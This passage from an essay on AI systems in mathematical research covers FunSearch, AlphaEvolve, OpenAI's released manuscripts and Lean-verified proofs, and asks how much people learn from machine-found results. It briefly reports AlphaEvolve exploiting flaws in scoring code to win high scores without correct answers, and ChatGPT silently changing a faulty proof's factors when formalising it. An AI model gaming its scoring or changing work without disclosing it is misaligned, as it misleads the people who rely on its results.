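The language model can make any number of mistakes, because the computer discards functions that fail or score badly.

A very simple priority function ranks strings with fewer 2s first. For *n* = 2, it gives the best possible answer, the four strings above. For *n* = 8, it keeps the 256 strings made of 0s and 1s, then rejects everything else, because any string with a 2 completes a line with two of those already kept. The largest previously known cap set had 496 strings, and FunSearch found a function that gives 512.

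This result is easy to check. Any two strings determine the third string on their line, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is never in the set. Nobody has proved that 512 is the largest possible size.

Writing out the 512 strings takes 4,096 digits, while the priority function takes a few dozen lines of code. The researchers argue that searching for programs favours answers with low Kolmogorov complexity, and that experts can read such programs and learn from them. Among programs with the same scores, FunSearch is more likely to show the shorter ones to the language model.

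People could read these programs partly because they were short, and probably also because they used loops, counts and comparisons that any programmer knows. The language model used these because it had learned from code that people wrote.

### What the mathematicians did with the program

The researchers didn't test readers, but they read the function for 512 strings and used it to work out an explicit construction of the same set by hand.

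The researchers learned more from another program. Mathematicians build cap sets for very large *n* out of smaller collections called admissible sets, and this FunSearch program produced a new one made of 12-digit strings. They noticed that its code handled the 12 positions in four groups of three. They then found that rotating the digits within any group turned each string in the set into another string in the set, a symmetry FunSearch had not been set up to look for.

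The researchers used the symmetry to narrow the search. If a set has the symmetry, including one string means including up to 3⁴ = 81 strings in total, so the program has far fewer choices. This let FunSearch handle longer strings. Mathematicians measure progress by a number *c* such that the largest cap sets grow at least roughly as fast as *c*ⁿ. The best known value was 2.2180. The 12-digit set raised it to 2.2184, and the search with symmetry raised it to 2.2202.

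The gain is small, about 10% for every 100 digits, and the true value could be as high as 2.756. But it is some of the best evidence that people can learn from a short program, because readers noticed a fact in the code that they hadn't known and used it to get a better result. This comes close to meeting Michie's ultra-strong standard, that people get better at a task by using what a program has learned. The evidence is weaker because the readers had built the system themselves, and because they improved their result by running FunSearch again, so nobody knows how well they would have done without it.

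### Where AlphaEvolve's programs helped

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends the same idea to whole programs. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It matched the best known answer in most and improved on it in several.

They used AlphaEvolve in two ways, which differ in how much a reader can learn. In the first, AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for a good object within a time limit, often starting from the best object so far. An early program may make large improvements, while a later one may only refine the result. In that case, people can learn from the last program how to refine the object, but not why it is good.

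In the second, the program has to produce an answer for every size *n*, and AlphaEvolve scores it on several sizes. It can't rely on one stored answer, so it has to contain some kind of pattern. A person can try to read the pattern and prove that it always works.

This second approach was informative for a problem about Nikodym sets. The problem uses a grid that wraps round at the edges, as in modular addition. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in this grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the collection. Mathematicians want small ones. In *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025), Tao describes sets smaller than those given by random choice. He credits the initial ideas to the output of AlphaEvolve and another AI system, Deep Think, but he produced the final proofs himself. For a related problem in three dimensions, Deep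 Think proved that AlphaEvolve's pattern works, and a third system translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

Many other results were like the colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, easy to check but not very instructive. For example, AlphaEvolve found coordinates for 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, where the previous record was 592. The coordinates prove that 593 spheres fit, but they don't help mathematicians decide what to try in 12 dimensions.

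People sometimes improved on a machine's result with a pattern of their own. One problem compares the number of distinct sums a set of whole numbers can produce with the number of distinct differences. AlphaEvolve raised a measure of this from 1.1446 to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 numbers. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.1730 with a set of more than 10^43,546 numbers. Nobody could write out a set that large, so he had to describe it with a rule.

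Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting flaws in the scoring code, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. A high score therefore didn't guarantee a correct answer unless the scoring was exact.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the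 manuscripts as raw research data.

Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the wrong sign, but in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits an internal audit.

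A proof can contain a wrong step and still reach a correct result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) discusses eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. A checking program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in every one, which experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. AI reviewers can also miss errors. In another case from the *Notes*, leading models found nothing wrong with a draft proof in number theory after twelve rounds of checks, but OSVerify then found an error that affected three places.

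### What a check in Lean guarantees

Lean is much stricter than a human reviewer. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The most striking use so far came on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that certain points where a particular function equals zero all lie on one line, and it would give much sharper estimates of how many prime numbers there are. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the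 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it a day later on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

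The first and third grounds matter because Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a correct proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't establish the intended theorem. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven others, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

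A Lean proof also doesn't certify the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The theorem is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), a square times a number that isn't negative. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that uses (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty product is −1 when *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT used the correct factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Somebody who studied the written proof would still learn a false reason for the theorem.

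They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of these equations can break down in finite time, and published a paper and a Lean proof. In one lemma, the paper controls a function by using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean version needs five, which makes its claim weaker. The two also use different bounds and arguments for another estimate.

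Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code proves the result, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But mathematicians who want to know why solutions break down will naturally read the paper, and Lean has not checked the paper's argument. High-fidelity surrogate models raise the same problem.

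### Whether people can follow the arguments

Several mathematicians found the October manuscripts hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. A senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field. He thought seven were notable, and only one had a proof in Lean.

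Other readers were more favorable. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better. Hadari and Koberda write in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) that many of the papers contain sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections. All these are impressions of a few readers, mostly from the first days after the release, and nobody seems to have tested how much mathematicians learn from the manuscripts.

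*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares Lean proofs from 96 of OpenAI's projects with those in Mathlib. One measure is how much repetition a proof avoids. If a proof uses the same 100-line argument five times, proving it once and referring to it in one line each of the other four times would save 396 lines. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible savings of this kind, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Among proofs that call no automatic procedures, the figures were 55% and 86%.

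Aryal also found that many of the intermediate claims in OpenAI's proofs are unnecessary. Without such claims, 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be shorter, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. In a human proof, an intermediate claim usually shows the reader where the argument is going or names something the proof will use again. A claim that does neither gives people more to read.

These results suggest, but only indirectly, that OpenAI's proofs are harder to learn from. Aryal measured the code that Lean checks, not the English manuscripts. Volunteers also edit Mathlib so that others can reuse its results, and unedited human proofs might score lower too. The experiments with alien rules also suggest that a proof with no repetition can still be hard to read.

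AI systems may also prove theorems differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares the earlier results cited in AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. Proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs, and this difference was more likely for propositions with complex proofs. Readers can rely less on what they already know when following an unfamiliar proof, though it isn't necessarily a worse one.

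Some people have started to extract ideas from the manuscripts. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searches 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and constructions that mathematicians could use elsewhere, without certifying the proofs. Looking for ideas before checking the proofs is sensible if the ideas matter more than the individual theorems. An idea from a faulty proof may still be useful, but somebody has to check it before building on it.

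The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the clearest case of certainty without understanding. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Hadari and Koberda argue that when Lean's maintainers certified the proof, mathematicians gained public grounds for accepting the theorem, but still had to explain why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead.

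Rubinstein has begun that task with a guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, but it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. A specialist can therefore follow the overall plan but not yet the whole argument, which has roughly been the situation with the four-colour theorem since 1976. Here, however, the thirteen statements are in the language of classical number theory, so mathematicians can try to prove and explain them one at a time.

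Queloz and Beckmann would expect somebody who understands the proof to be able to teach it and answer unfamiliar questions about it. In late November 2026, even Alpöge was not quite in that position. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and acknowledged having only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in his own proof.
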